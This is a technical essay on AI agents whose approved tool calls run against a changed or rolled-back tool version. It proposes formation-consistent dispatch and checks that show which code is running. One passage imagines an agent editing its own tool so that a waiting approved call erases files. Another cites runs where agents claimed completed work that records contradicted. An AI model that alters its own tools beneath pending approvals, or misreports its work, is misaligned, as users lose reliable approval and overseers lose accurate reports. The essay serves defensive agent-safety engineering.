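The `create_repository` tool in GitHub's MCP server requires only a name. Until June 2026, it created a public repository if the agent left out the optional `private` field. SamMorrowDrums (2026), in *fix(repos): default create_repository to private when visibility omitted*, warned that agents could accidentally expose source code and its history this way, and changed the default to private. Version 1.4.0 followed on 17 June, and its documentation gives the new default in the field's description.

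Suppose an agent reads that description and asks for a repository named `project-x`, leaving out `private` because it wants the default. The user approves the call. Before it runs, the operator finds an unrelated fault in version 1.4 and goes back to version 1.3. The agent and the user both understood version 1.4 correctly, but version 1.3 accepts the call and creates a public repository.

| Value of `private` | Version 1.3 creates | Version 1.4 creates |
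|---|---|---|
| Left out | Public repository | Private repository |
| `true` | Private repository | Private repository |
| `false` | Public repository | Public repository |

If the agent had set `private` to `true`, the rollback would have made no difference. Both versions use the field's value when it is present and differ only in how they handle a missing field. An agent can therefore guard against a changed default by filling in every optional field that matters. This also shows the user what they are approving.

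Prompting a model to fill in safe values does not control which version of the tool handles the call. In one test, prompts led models to fill in safe values, but nine of the 16 completed calls still reached a different version from the one described to the model. Having the model reread the definition did not help either. In eight trials, the client never requested a new tool list from the server in response, so the model was presumably rereading its old copy.

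Setting a value explicitly also fails if the version that receives the call does not use the field. Microsoft's MCP server for its Azure cloud has a tool that creates a Redis database. Earlier releases always left public network access on, whereas later ones turn it off unless the agent asks for it. An agent using a later release could set public access to off, but if its call reached an earlier release that ignored the field, the database would still allow public access.

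### When the definition stays the same

The researchers reproduced the failure with official releases of tool servers, including those for GitHub and Azure. They held 12 calls during an update, and all 12 had the changed effect when they ran. The control calls, for which the software stayed the same, did not. Because the researchers deliberately timed the updates to happen while the calls were held, the result shows that nothing in the ordinary path stops such a call. It doesn't show how often an update arrives at the wrong moment.

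One possible safeguard is to compare the definition the model saw with the server's current one and refuse the call if they differ. This would have caught the change at GitHub, because SamMorrowDrums also rewrote the field's description and added the default to the schema. But the tests included changes in behaviour that left the definition identical, and this check would miss those. Matching definitions also don't prove that the version is the same, since GitHub's versions 1.4.0 and 1.5.0 were different programs that presented the same definitions.

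Security fixes could easily change what a tool call does. In older releases of a standard MCP server for Git, an agent could overwrite a file on the computer by passing an extra option to the tool that compares versions of a file. Later releases reject these requests. A developer can make this kind of fix without changing the tool's name, arguments or description, and a rollback would undo it just as quietly. If the tool's definition still matches the one the agent has, the server will probably accept the call, but the match is only weak evidence of what the call will do.

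Approvals of files have a similar weakness. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) examined the history of 20 public code repositories, where a person might approve one file, such as a deployment script, that reads several others. Of the 542 commits that changed any of these files, 296 left the approved file as it was, so a check on that file alone would have missed more than half of them.

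### Similar failures with other causes

Programmers call the general problem a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which something changes after a program checks it but before the program acts on it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studied this in agents that check something with one call and rely on it in a later one. Its monitor looks for risky pairs of calls and can merge them into a single tool, leaving less time for a change between them. Monitoring, merging and rewritten prompts together reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8% on 66 tasks, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). Merging calls would not protect `project-x`, because the change happens while a single call is waiting.

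The web-browsing agents in *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) are closer to the GitHub case. The page changes after an agent chooses where to click, so the same click does something else. However, the program that carries out the click stays the same.

A tool call can also change on its way to a program that has stayed the same. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined 47,828 shell commands written by agents. Of the 426 that failed because Bash or Python could not parse them, 306 had been valid until the software in between altered them, for instance by merging backslashes. The agents received error messages that made their own text look like the cause. An agent could then waste time correcting a valid command or wrongly decide that its tool had changed, and either way it would have a false picture of its harness.

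### Formation-consistent dispatch

The researchers' remedy is formation-consistent dispatch (FCD). "Formation" is when the model writes the call, and "dispatch" is sending it to the program that will handle it. FCD fixes at formation which versions may handle the call, and no later decision can add other versions.

The design puts a gateway between the harness and the tool servers, and keeps a registry of versions. A version includes the configuration as well as the code, so two servers with the same code and different settings count as different versions. A call goes through four steps:

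1. The harness keeps an unalterable copy of the tool definitions it gives the model, with a signed credential for the exact version behind them. When the model writes a call, the harness attaches this credential in a part of the request that the model does not see. If the harness fetches a newer tool list while the call is waiting, the call keeps its original credential.
2. The harness may also record one successor, another version that can handle this particular call if the original is gone. This requires evidence that the successor would do nothing beyond what the call's approval allows. The evidence comes either from a human reviewer or from an analysis of the successor's source code.
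3. When the call is ready to run, the gateway sends it to the original version if that is still in service. It may use the successor only after the operator has fully retired the original, which includes settling the outcome of every call the original had already accepted.
4. Immediately before the tool acts, a guard checks that the program about to act is the version that the gateway chose, and that the call has not already used its one-time permission.

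If no permitted version is available, the call ends without taking effect. The agent then has to write a new call from the current definition, and the user may have to approve it again.

Step 3 is cautious because a server that has stopped answering might already have carried out the action, and a gateway that switched to the successor at once could then repeat it. The researchers compared FCD with a simpler design that switched whenever the original was unreachable. In 20 trials where the original still had a call in progress, the simpler design ran the successor every time and FCD refused every time. The guard in step 4 covers cases where the network starts sending calls to another version after the gateway has made its choice. In a test of this, the guard stopped all 20 calls, while the simpler design let all 20 reach the wrong version.

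### Deciding whether another version is safe

To decide whether a version can be a successor, FCD considers the specific call, because a version can be safe for one call and unsafe for another. Let $i$ be the call and $v$ the other version. $C_i$ is the set of effects that the call's approval allows, $E(v,i)$ is the set of relevant effects that $v$ would really have, and $S(v,i)$ is what the analysis of the source code predicts it could have. The version qualifies if

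$$E(v,i) \subseteq S(v,i) \subseteq C_i$$

The prediction has to cover everything that the program might really do, and the approval has to cover everything in the prediction.

$C_i$ allows the creation of a private repository named `project-x`. If the call leaves out `private`, the analysis of version 1.3 predicts a public repository, which is outside $C_i$, so version 1.3 does not qualify. If the call sets `private` to `true`, the analysis predicts a private repository, so version 1.3 qualifies.

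Software can check the second inclusion mechanically. Checking the first depends on a profile, a human-reviewed description of how one tool's code works. If the profile omits something the tool does, the check can pass a call it should have stopped.

FCD can also reject a version that satisfies the formula if the evidence arrives after the call is formed. In one test, the researchers retired GitHub's version 1.4 while a call was waiting, and offered version 1.5 with evidence that it was safe. When the call had recorded this evidence as it was formed, it ran in all three trials. When the same evidence arrived afterwards, the waiting call never ran, though a newly written call did.

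The researchers defend blocking the action, even if it is harmless, because approval may depend on who wrote the program and what it can access, as well as on its effect. They accept that a user could choose a broader rule that approves in advance every future version that stays within $C_i$. That rule seems reasonable for creating a private repository, if the analysis is reliable, but a company that approves a payment might have good reason to insist on the stricter one.

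### Pinning, denial and approval on six calls

The researchers then compared FCD with three simpler policies. They used two calls, one that set `private` to `true` and one that omitted the field, and repeated each three times. The agent's harness formed the calls under version 1.4, with approval. The researchers then retired that version, leaving version 1.3.

| Policy | Explicit calls completed | Calls without the field completed | Public repositories | Calls needing new approval |
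|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pin each call to its original version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Refuse version 1.3 for all waiting calls | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Allow version 1.3 for all waiting calls | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 | 0 |
| FCD | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 3 |

FCD kept the three harmless calls and stopped the three that would have created public repositories. The demonstration used two different calls, and its outcome follows almost directly from the rules. It doesn't show how many calls FCD would save in practice, which would depend on how often agents leave out fields whose defaults have changed and how often operators retire a version while calls are waiting for it.

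Pinning also does badly here only because version 1.4, the original, is gone. Had the operator kept it running, pinning would have completed all six calls and created six private repositories. Temporal, a system for running long business processes, offers this option. According to its *Worker Versioning*, a pinned process is guaranteed to finish on the version where it started. The operator has to keep that version running until then, so Temporal recommends automatic upgrades for processes that will outlast that version. OpenAI's *Human in the loop*, the Python counterpart of the guide above, recommends storing a version marker with any run that may wait a while for approval, so that the matching code can resume it.

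For calls that wait an hour or a day, keeping the old version available is probably the simplest answer, as long as that version has no security flaw. FCD also does this while it can. Its successors matter for calls that wait longer than anyone wants to maintain the old version.

Other designs require more repeated approvals but have simpler rules. In *Loop Engineering* (2026), a person's approval of a coding agent's work applies to one exact version of the code and lapses if the agent adds a commit, even though the branch name stays the same. In *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), an approval also lapses if the relevant data change. For example, if a company approves paying an invoice and then blocks the vendor, the approval no longer authorises the payment. FCD alone would not stop that payment, because the company's records have changed but the program has not.

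### What the method depends on

The researchers wrote profiles for one tool on each of four servers and tested them on 32 official releases. The profiles worked without changes on 29. The other three releases came from a database tool whose developers had rearranged its code, so the system referred them to a person. The researchers chose releases around known changes in behaviour, so 29 out of 32 is not an estimate for tools in general. Someone would still have to write and review a profile for each new tool that needed automatic successors.

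FCD also depends on several components being trustworthy, including the harness, the gateway, the registry and the operator's list of everything that can affect a tool's behaviour. If the operator leaves a setting off that list, such as the one that controls whether new repositories are public, changing it does not create a new version in the registry, so the guard cannot detect the change. Calls stop when the registry is unavailable.

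In a test on three cloud machines, FCD added only about 10 milliseconds to a typical call. With 32 calls at a time, throughput fell to 62.7% of its level without FCD, which would matter more for a busy service than for one person's assistant.

FCD sends a call to the tool version that the model's definition described, but it does not correct what the agent believes about its tools. It therefore helps only if the model followed that definition. An agent that wrote `attendees` out of habit, as in the calendar experiment, would still create a meeting with no guests, even though FCD had sent the call to the right version. Because the model never sees the credential, it also cannot learn from a successful call which version handled it. An agent might create `project-x` through the old version and then wrongly assume that its next call will go there too.

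### When the agent makes the update

Operators made the updates in these tests, but an agent that edits its own tools could change a tool while its own call to that tool is waiting. Suppose an agent has a clean-up tool that moves old files to an archive, and the harness reads the tool's script each time the tool runs. In one turn, the agent asks to clean up the folder `reports` and to edit the script so that it erases files instead. Both requests need approval, and the user approves only the edit at first. OpenAI's software kit allows this because approved calls can continue while others wait. When the user approves the clean-up an hour later, the tool erases the files that it would have archived when the agent wrote the call.

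The agent's self-model could be stale here if it assumes that the waiting call will still archive the files. The agent could also know that the script has changed but fail to connect the change with its earlier request. The user is in a worse position, because the approval request may look the same as it did before the edit. If the tool needed a restart, the danger would begin only when the new script became active, so which version the call ran would depend on when the restart happened.

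FCD's full procedure would be hard to apply to such a script, because the agent may have written it minutes earlier and nobody has registered it or reviewed a profile for it. A harness could use only the strict part of the method. It would record a fingerprint of the script and its settings when the model writes the call, compare it just before execution, and cancel the call if either has changed. The agent can write a new call in seconds, so the main drawback is having to ask the user again. The harness would have to run the same copy of the script that it checked, or the script could be edited between the check and execution.

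The component that makes this comparison must also be out of the agent's reach, like BoxBox's kernel.

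## Checks that show which version is running, and how to measure the error rate

After an agent edits its search tool, re-reading the file doesn't show which code the server has loaded. The agent needs evidence from the running program. The table compares five checks that can provide this evidence and two harness rules that make mistakes less likely.

| Check or rule | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
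|---|---|---|---|
| Content hash computed when the code loads and reported by the process | A process that loaded something other than the stored file | Files and settings left out of the hash; code that loaded but doesn't work | A small addition to each tool, and one call per check |
| Harmless visible change that must appear in the next call's result | Old code on the path that the agent's calls take | Other edited parts that did not load; other copies of the server | An extra edit and a test call |
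| Process start time against file time | A process that started before the last edit | Edits within seconds of the start; files the checker cannot find | Access to the process list; false alarms after a hot reload |
| Linux's record of deleted files still in use | Programs and libraries replaced while running | Python files, which a process reads and then closes | Often administrator rights |
| Tool version logged with every call | Which version handled each past call | A restart since the last call | Storage, and someone to read the logs |
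| Tool set fixed for the length of a request | Tools that change while the agent is using them | New behaviour behind an unchanged definition | New tools wait for the next request |
| No further action until activation is confirmed | A failed or delayed activation, before it affects the work | Whatever the confirming check misses | Waiting, with a time limit |

For a tool that an agent edits often, the best checks to combine are probably a load-time hash and a visible change. The hash can cover every loaded file, and the visible change tests the path the agent actually uses to call the tool.

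### Old code that reports the new version number

The version number a server reports may not match the code it is running, depending on where the server gets the number. The web application career-ops-ui (2026) had a status page that read the number from the file `package.json` at every request. In August, a tester found a server that reported version 1.228.4 but returned "not found" for an address that version 1.228.3 had added. The process had started before the update, so it was still running the old code but reading the version number from the updated file.

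The developers changed the program to read the version number once, when the code loads, and keep it in memory, so a stale process now reports the old version.

A version check had worked for the same project a day earlier. According to career-ops-ui's notes, the program that copies files to the server stopped partway through, but the deployment still reported success, and only a later version check revealed the problem. The check probably worked that time because the new `package.json` had not reached the server either.

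A version command can also mislead an agent. bluebirdback describes an OpenClaw upgrade after which `openclaw --version` showed the new version while the gateway was still running 2026.3.11. The command started a new process from the updated program, but the gateway ran from an old copy in another folder, so restarting the gateway launched the old copy again.

Even a script written to verify which version is running can check the wrong thing. The verification script in Codebase MCP Server's *Quick Server Restart Guide* ends with the message "Server is running correct code." But most of the checks it lists, such as the Git branch, the commit and the presence of two bug fixes, describe files on disk. Following the whole guide is safer than relying on the script alone, because the guide also includes steps for stopping the old server, confirming that it has stopped, and testing each fix through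 the new one.

A version number can also make new code look old. mtp1402 (2026) reported in *Successful deployment not being served* that an application on the hosting service Railway kept showing an outdated version after several deployments and two manual restarts. Every deployment had worked, but the developer had been updating the version in a comment at the top of the file, while the line that supplied the reported number still read "1.7.0". An agent that changes a search limit could easily forget to update the version number too, whereas a hash of the file changes whenever the file does.

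### What a load-time hash covers

The server hashes the code it loads at startup and keeps the hash in memory. The harness hashes the stored file and compares the two hashes. If they differ, the server has not loaded the current file.

Compiled programs can contain the same information. The developers of codelens-mcp, an MCP server that helps agents read code, added it after a running server kept its old behaviour even though the source code and the compiled program on disk were up to date. One call now returns the program's version, the Git commit it was built from and, according to its source code, the time the process started.

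A commit identifies a version less precisely than a hash does. The build script for codelens-mcp runs again when the Git history changes, but not after every edit to the source. An agent that edits the code and rebuilds without committing could therefore get a new program labeled with the old commit.

The coding agent Crush had a worse version of this problem. Its client restarted the server when their version numbers differed, but during development both had the version "devel", so the client never restarted a stale server. *fix: detect stale server during development with BuildID* (Groot, May 2026) added an identifier taken from the time the program file was last modified. The program reads this time only once, at startup, which avoids the problem career-ops-ui had.

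Hashing one file isn't enough if the tool loads others. *Trellis* (2026), which describes a system that checks agents' code edits with a compiler, notes that a change to an included file can alter the result even when the main file stays the same. To save time, Trellis rehashes a file only if its size or modification time has changed. Changing a limit from 10 to 50 leaves the size the same, so this shortcut would catch the edit only if the modification time changed.

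A matching hash is also weak evidence of how the agent will behave. Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, compared many versions of an agent's harness and found almost no correlation between how much the code differed and how much the results differed. After a partial reload, the search module can also return the new hash while the main program still uses its own copy of the old limit.

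### Making a change that shows

An agent can detect that kind of partial reload by adding something harmless to the tool's output, such as a new label, and looking for it in the next result. mwesigye10 used this method on Railway in *Deployment successful” but the service keeps serving OLD code (stale build/image)*. The application's main page returned a label written in the source code, and after a new commit changed the label, the live page still showed the old one.

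Each edit needs a new label, or an old result could pass the test. The label should also come from the code that the agent changed. If the label is in the code that formats results and the limit is in the search module, the new label can appear while the old limit is still in force. A label in the tool's definition would test only whether the client had fetched a new definition.

Both checks depend on the agent deciding to run them. *Springdrift* (2026) avoids this problem for other status information by having the harness add a summary of the live system, including its uptime, to the model's input in every cycle. A harness could add each tool's load-time hash in the same way. It would also need to state what changed, since a version number alone barely helped the calendar agents.

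### Start times and deleted files

Some checks need no change to the tool. On Linux, the program needrestart looks for processes still using outdated code. According to needrestart's *interpreter support*, it compares the time a process started with the time its source files last changed. For a Python program, it finds those files by searching the code for import statements, and it cannot get a verified list of what the process actually loaded.

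By default, needrestart ignores differences of up to two seconds between when a process started and when its file changed, because Linux does not record start times precisely enough. The manual describes missed changes as extreme cases, but they could be more common with an agent, which may start a server and edit its file a second later.

The check for deleted files works because a process that is already using a library keeps the old copy when an update installs a new one under the same name, and Linux marks the old file as deleted. The Debian tool checkrestart looks for such processes. Its manual page, debian-goodies' *checkrestart(1)*, says that the tool needs administrator rights and that administrators should not rely on its output completely. This check suits compiled programs but would probably find nothing after an edit to a Python search tool, because Python does not keep its source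 files open.

### Logs, fixed tool sets and waiting for confirmation

A log shows which version handled earlier calls. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Amazon that diagnoses warehouse alarms with tools that a language model wrote. The log records the tool's version, inputs and outputs for every call, and a second agent reviews the records in batches. The reviews and a reproducible error from one tool exposed three inconsistencies in the surrounding systems. In one, a data source silently switched from percentages to decimals, so 75 became 0.75.

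The tool's version had not changed in that case, so the reviewing agent could not have caught the problem from the version alone. It noticed because the values had shifted. For a tool that an agent edits, the logged version should be the load-time hash from the process that handled the call. A harness that reads the version from the tool's file would make the same error as career-ops-ui's status page.

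Another approach is to simplify the rules for the agent. *From Prompt to Harness* (Li, 2026) describes a small coding agent, Coderlet, that defines its tools before the first model call of a request and keeps them until the request ends. Configuration changes apply only to later requests. An agent that edits its search tool under this rule can assume that the old tool will handle the rest of the request, but it cannot test the new one until the next request. The rule works only if it also covers the programs behind the definitions, because a tool server that restarts by itself could load the new code partway through a request.

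The strictest rule is to hold the agent's next action until a check confirms that the new version is running. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives a sensible standard for this check: evidence of an observable change, verified outside the model's own reasoning. A hash that the harness obtains from the new process meets this standard, but the agent's statement that it restarted the server does not.

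This rule needs a time limit because the activation may itself be waiting for the agent's turn to end, as can happen in OpenClaw. When the limit expires, the harness should tell the agent that the running version is unknown. Li recommends the same for tool calls whose outcome is uncertain.

### Every copy must answer

One response showing the new version is enough only if a single copy of the tool is running. Even on a personal computer, two open sessions of a coding agent may each have launched their own search server. Restarting the server in one session leaves the old code running in the other.

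Synadia's *NATS Server Version Mismatch*, a guide for the messaging system NATS, recommends checking every server's version and how long it has been running. A mix of versions is normal during an upgrade, when the servers with the new version have just restarted. An old version on a server that has been running for weeks suggests that someone forgot to upgrade it.

The check also needs to account for servers that don't reply. One of the guide's sample programs collects replies until none arrives for two seconds, then compares the versions it has received. If the outdated server replies too late, the versions received will all match. The harness therefore needs a list of the copies that should reply, which Synadia also recommends keeping, and should treat a missing reply as a failed check.

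Repeated test calls are a poor substitute for such a list because they can miss an old version, as they could have missed Knight's eighth server. Garbutt (2022) reported in *Traffic hitting deleted Google App Engine versions* that about 25% of requests to an application seemed to reach a version that no longer officially existed. Even at that rate, ten random calls would all miss the deleted version about 6% of the time.

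A list of running copies can also be incomplete. *Orphaned zombie container running stale code (backend service)* (Anonymous, 2026) describes a copy on Railway that kept running after several new deployments. Its queries to a database table that no longer existed caused errors, which contained its host name and an older version of the software that ran it. The logs of whatever the tool connects to can therefore reveal copies missing from the list.

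### The search-tool edit from start to rollback

In this example, an agent raises the limit in its search tool from 10 to 50. A supervising program, which the agent cannot edit, starts and stops the server. The server reports the hash of the code it loaded and the time it started. The hashes and times are invented.

| Moment | Hash of the stored file | Hash reported by the server | Server started | Limit in force |
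|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | `a41c` | `a41c` | 09:00 | 10 |
| After the edit | `7e09` | `a41c` | 09:00 | 10 |
| After a failed activation | `7e09` | `a41c` | 09:00 | 10 |
| After a correction and a restart | `c3d2` | `c3d2` | 10:20 | 50 |
| After restoring the old file | `a41c` | `c3d2` | 10:20 | 50 |
| After the rollback restart | `a41c` | `a41c` | 11:05 | 10 |

1. **Record the starting point.** The two hashes match, so the agent knows that the server has loaded the stored file. It saves a copy of that file.
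2. **Edit.** The agent changes the limit and adds the label `limit-50` to the search results. The hashes now differ, so the next search will still return at most ten results.
3. **Try to activate.** The supervisor starts a new server beside the old one and will stop the old one only when the new one reports `7e09`. The edit contains a typing error, so the new server crashes and the old one stays in service, much as Tan and colleagues' kernel keeps the old runtime after a failed update. The hashes are the same as they were before the attempt and cannot distinguish a failed activation from one that has not started. The supervisor has to report the failure explicitly.
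4. **Correct and confirm.** The agent fixes the error, and this time the new server reports the expected hash. The agent then searches through its ordinary tool for a word that occurs in hundreds of documents. It gets 50 results with the new label. It also confirms that the tool's definition is current and corrects its notes.
5. **Roll back.** Lists of 50 long documents turn out to take up too much of the model's input, so the agent restores the saved file. The limit is still 50 until the server restarts.
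6. **Confirm the rollback.** After the restart, both hashes are `a41c` again, exactly as they were at the beginning. The start time of 11:05 shows that this is a new process and not an old copy that never stopped. A search for the common word returns ten results without the label.

The agent still has to remove the new version's effects, as *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* recommends, including any saved lists of 50 results and the note that the limit is 50. Programs that use the tool may also need a restart. For example, OpenClaw's *updates and rollbacks* describes a newer client that keeps trying to connect to an older gateway after a downgrade, using a protocol the gateway does not support.

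### What published studies measure instead

Repeated literature searches up to December 2026 found no study comparing what agents believe about their running tools with what is actually running. The closest results concern other errors.

In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents modified existing agent products. In 13 of the 33 runs that produced something to test, the records contradicted a claim made during execution that work was complete. One modified version of OpenClaw made 53 calls through its new code and the product refused them all, yet the run passed its basic validity checks. These agents or their products were wrong about what had been done, but the figures don't show whether either was wrong about which version was running.

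*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tests whether agents know when they need a tool, and counts both unnecessary and missing calls. It does not cover versions, but counting both kinds of error would also suit a test of whether agents know which version is running.

### An experiment that would measure the error directly

The experiment needs an edit that makes the agent's next call show which version of the tool it has in mind. A change of unit works well. For example, the search tool's argument for the maximum age of a document could count days in the old version and weeks in the new one. To find documents from the past four weeks, the agent would have to send 28 to the old version and 4 to the new one. A change to the search limit is less suitable, because an agent might run one broad search just to find out how many results come back.

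Each trial would go as follows:

1. The agent uses the tool several times and then, at the user's request, changes the unit from days to weeks. The tool's definition mentions only a "maximum age", so it fits both versions.
2. The harness replies that it has saved the file and that the server may restart at any time. A random draw then decides whether the server restarts before the next search. The harness records the server's load-time hash, which establishes the running version $H$.
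3. The experimenter makes two copies of the whole system, including the agent's conversation and the server. In one copy, the experimenter asks which unit the next search will use, and the agent may answer "days", "weeks" or "not sure".
4. In the other copy, the agent receives no question, only a request for contracts from the past four weeks. The experimenter records the number in its first search and whether it checked the server beforehand.

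The reply in the second step has to be true. If the harness reported a restart that had not happened, the experiment would measure how much agents trust a false message. The agent also needs a way to check which version is running, such as a command that returns the server's hash. Otherwise "not sure" would be the only justified answer.

The random draw matters because careful agents may restart their tools more often. If agents decided for themselves, a low error rate after restarts could come from the restart or from the kind of agent that asks for one. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) had a similar problem. It made coding agents' tools fail for two calls at a fixed point in 1,632 runs, but which tool failed first depended on what the agent was already doing. The results therefore could not establish whether the agent's next step was affected by which tool failed.

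Using two copies keeps the question from prompting a check in the run where the experimenter observes the action. But a language model's output varies, so the copy that answers "weeks" might have sent 28 if it had been asked to search. The combinations in the table are therefore clearer over many trials than in one.

| Statement | First search | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The agent has the running version in mind |
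| Right | Wrong | Old habit or a slip |
| Wrong | Wrong | Stale self-model |
| Wrong | Right | Chance, or a check before the search |

"Not sure" should have its own category, because an agent that is unsure and then checks has done nothing wrong. A program can score the searches, and a second model can classify the free-text answers without knowing which condition each came from. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) used this kind of blind classification for agents' replies in 320 coding runs.

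### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the experiment has 300 trials, half with the edit activated and half without, and the agent names the wrong unit in 30 of the 150 unactivated trials and in 3 of the 150 activated ones.

The observed error rates are 20% and 2%. A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance alone might have moved them. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent trials, the Wilson interval, which works well for small rates, is

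$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

| Edit | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unactivated | 30 of 150 | 20% | 14.4% to 27.1% |
| Activated | 3 of 150 | 2% | 0.7% to 5.7% |

The difference is 18 percentage points, with an interval from about 11 to 25. This agent leans towards believing its edits are live, but it does not assume so every time, or it would have been wrong in all 150 unactivated trials.

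The intervals are too narrow if the trials' results are positively correlated. Suppose the 150 unactivated trials came from 15 conversations with ten edits each, with a correlation of 0.1 between trials in the same conversation. They would carry about as much information as $150/(1+9\times 0.1)\approx 79$ independent trials, and the interval for the 20% rate would widen to between 13% and 30%. Using a new conversation for each trial avoids this.

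### From error rates to errors per 100 iterations

How often such errors occur in practice also depends on how often an agent edits its tools and how many of those edits are live by the next call. Let $m$ be the number of edits in 100 iterations of work, $a$ the share that are live by the next call, and $E_1$ and $E_0$ the error rates for activated and unactivated edits. With one test point per edit, the expected number of errors is

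$$N=m\,\big[a\,E_1+(1-a)\,E_0\big]$$

The table's error rates of 2% and 20% are invented. The two lower edit frequencies are real and come from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex in *El Agente Forjador*, with each iteration that contained any edits counted as one edit.

| Edits per 100 iterations | 90% live by the next call | 50% live | None live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.05 errors | 0.13 | 0.24 |
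| 12.8 | 0.49 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 11 | 20 |

Testing only unactivated edits would be a mistake, because the expected number of errors depends on how common each kind of edit is as well as on its error rate. When 90% of edits are live, they account for almost half of the expected errors, even though an agent is only a tenth as likely to misjudge a live edit as an unactivated one.

These figures count wrong beliefs but don't measure their effects. One wrong belief about a unit could spoil a single search, or every search until the agent notices the error.

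### What zero errors in 300 trials would establish

An agent might make no errors at all. If its true error rate is $p$, the chance of no errors in 300 independent trials is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

If the true error rate were above about 1%, a perfect score would occur less than 5% of the time. At a 1% error rate, an agent that made 12.8 edits per 100 iterations would still make about 13 errors in 10,000 iterations.

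The result applies only to the mix of trials in the experiment. If the server had restarted in all 300 trials, the error rate for unactivated edits would still be unknown. With 150 trials of each kind and no errors, the upper limit for each rate is about 2%. Bringing both limits below 1% would take about 300 trials of each kind, or 600 in all.
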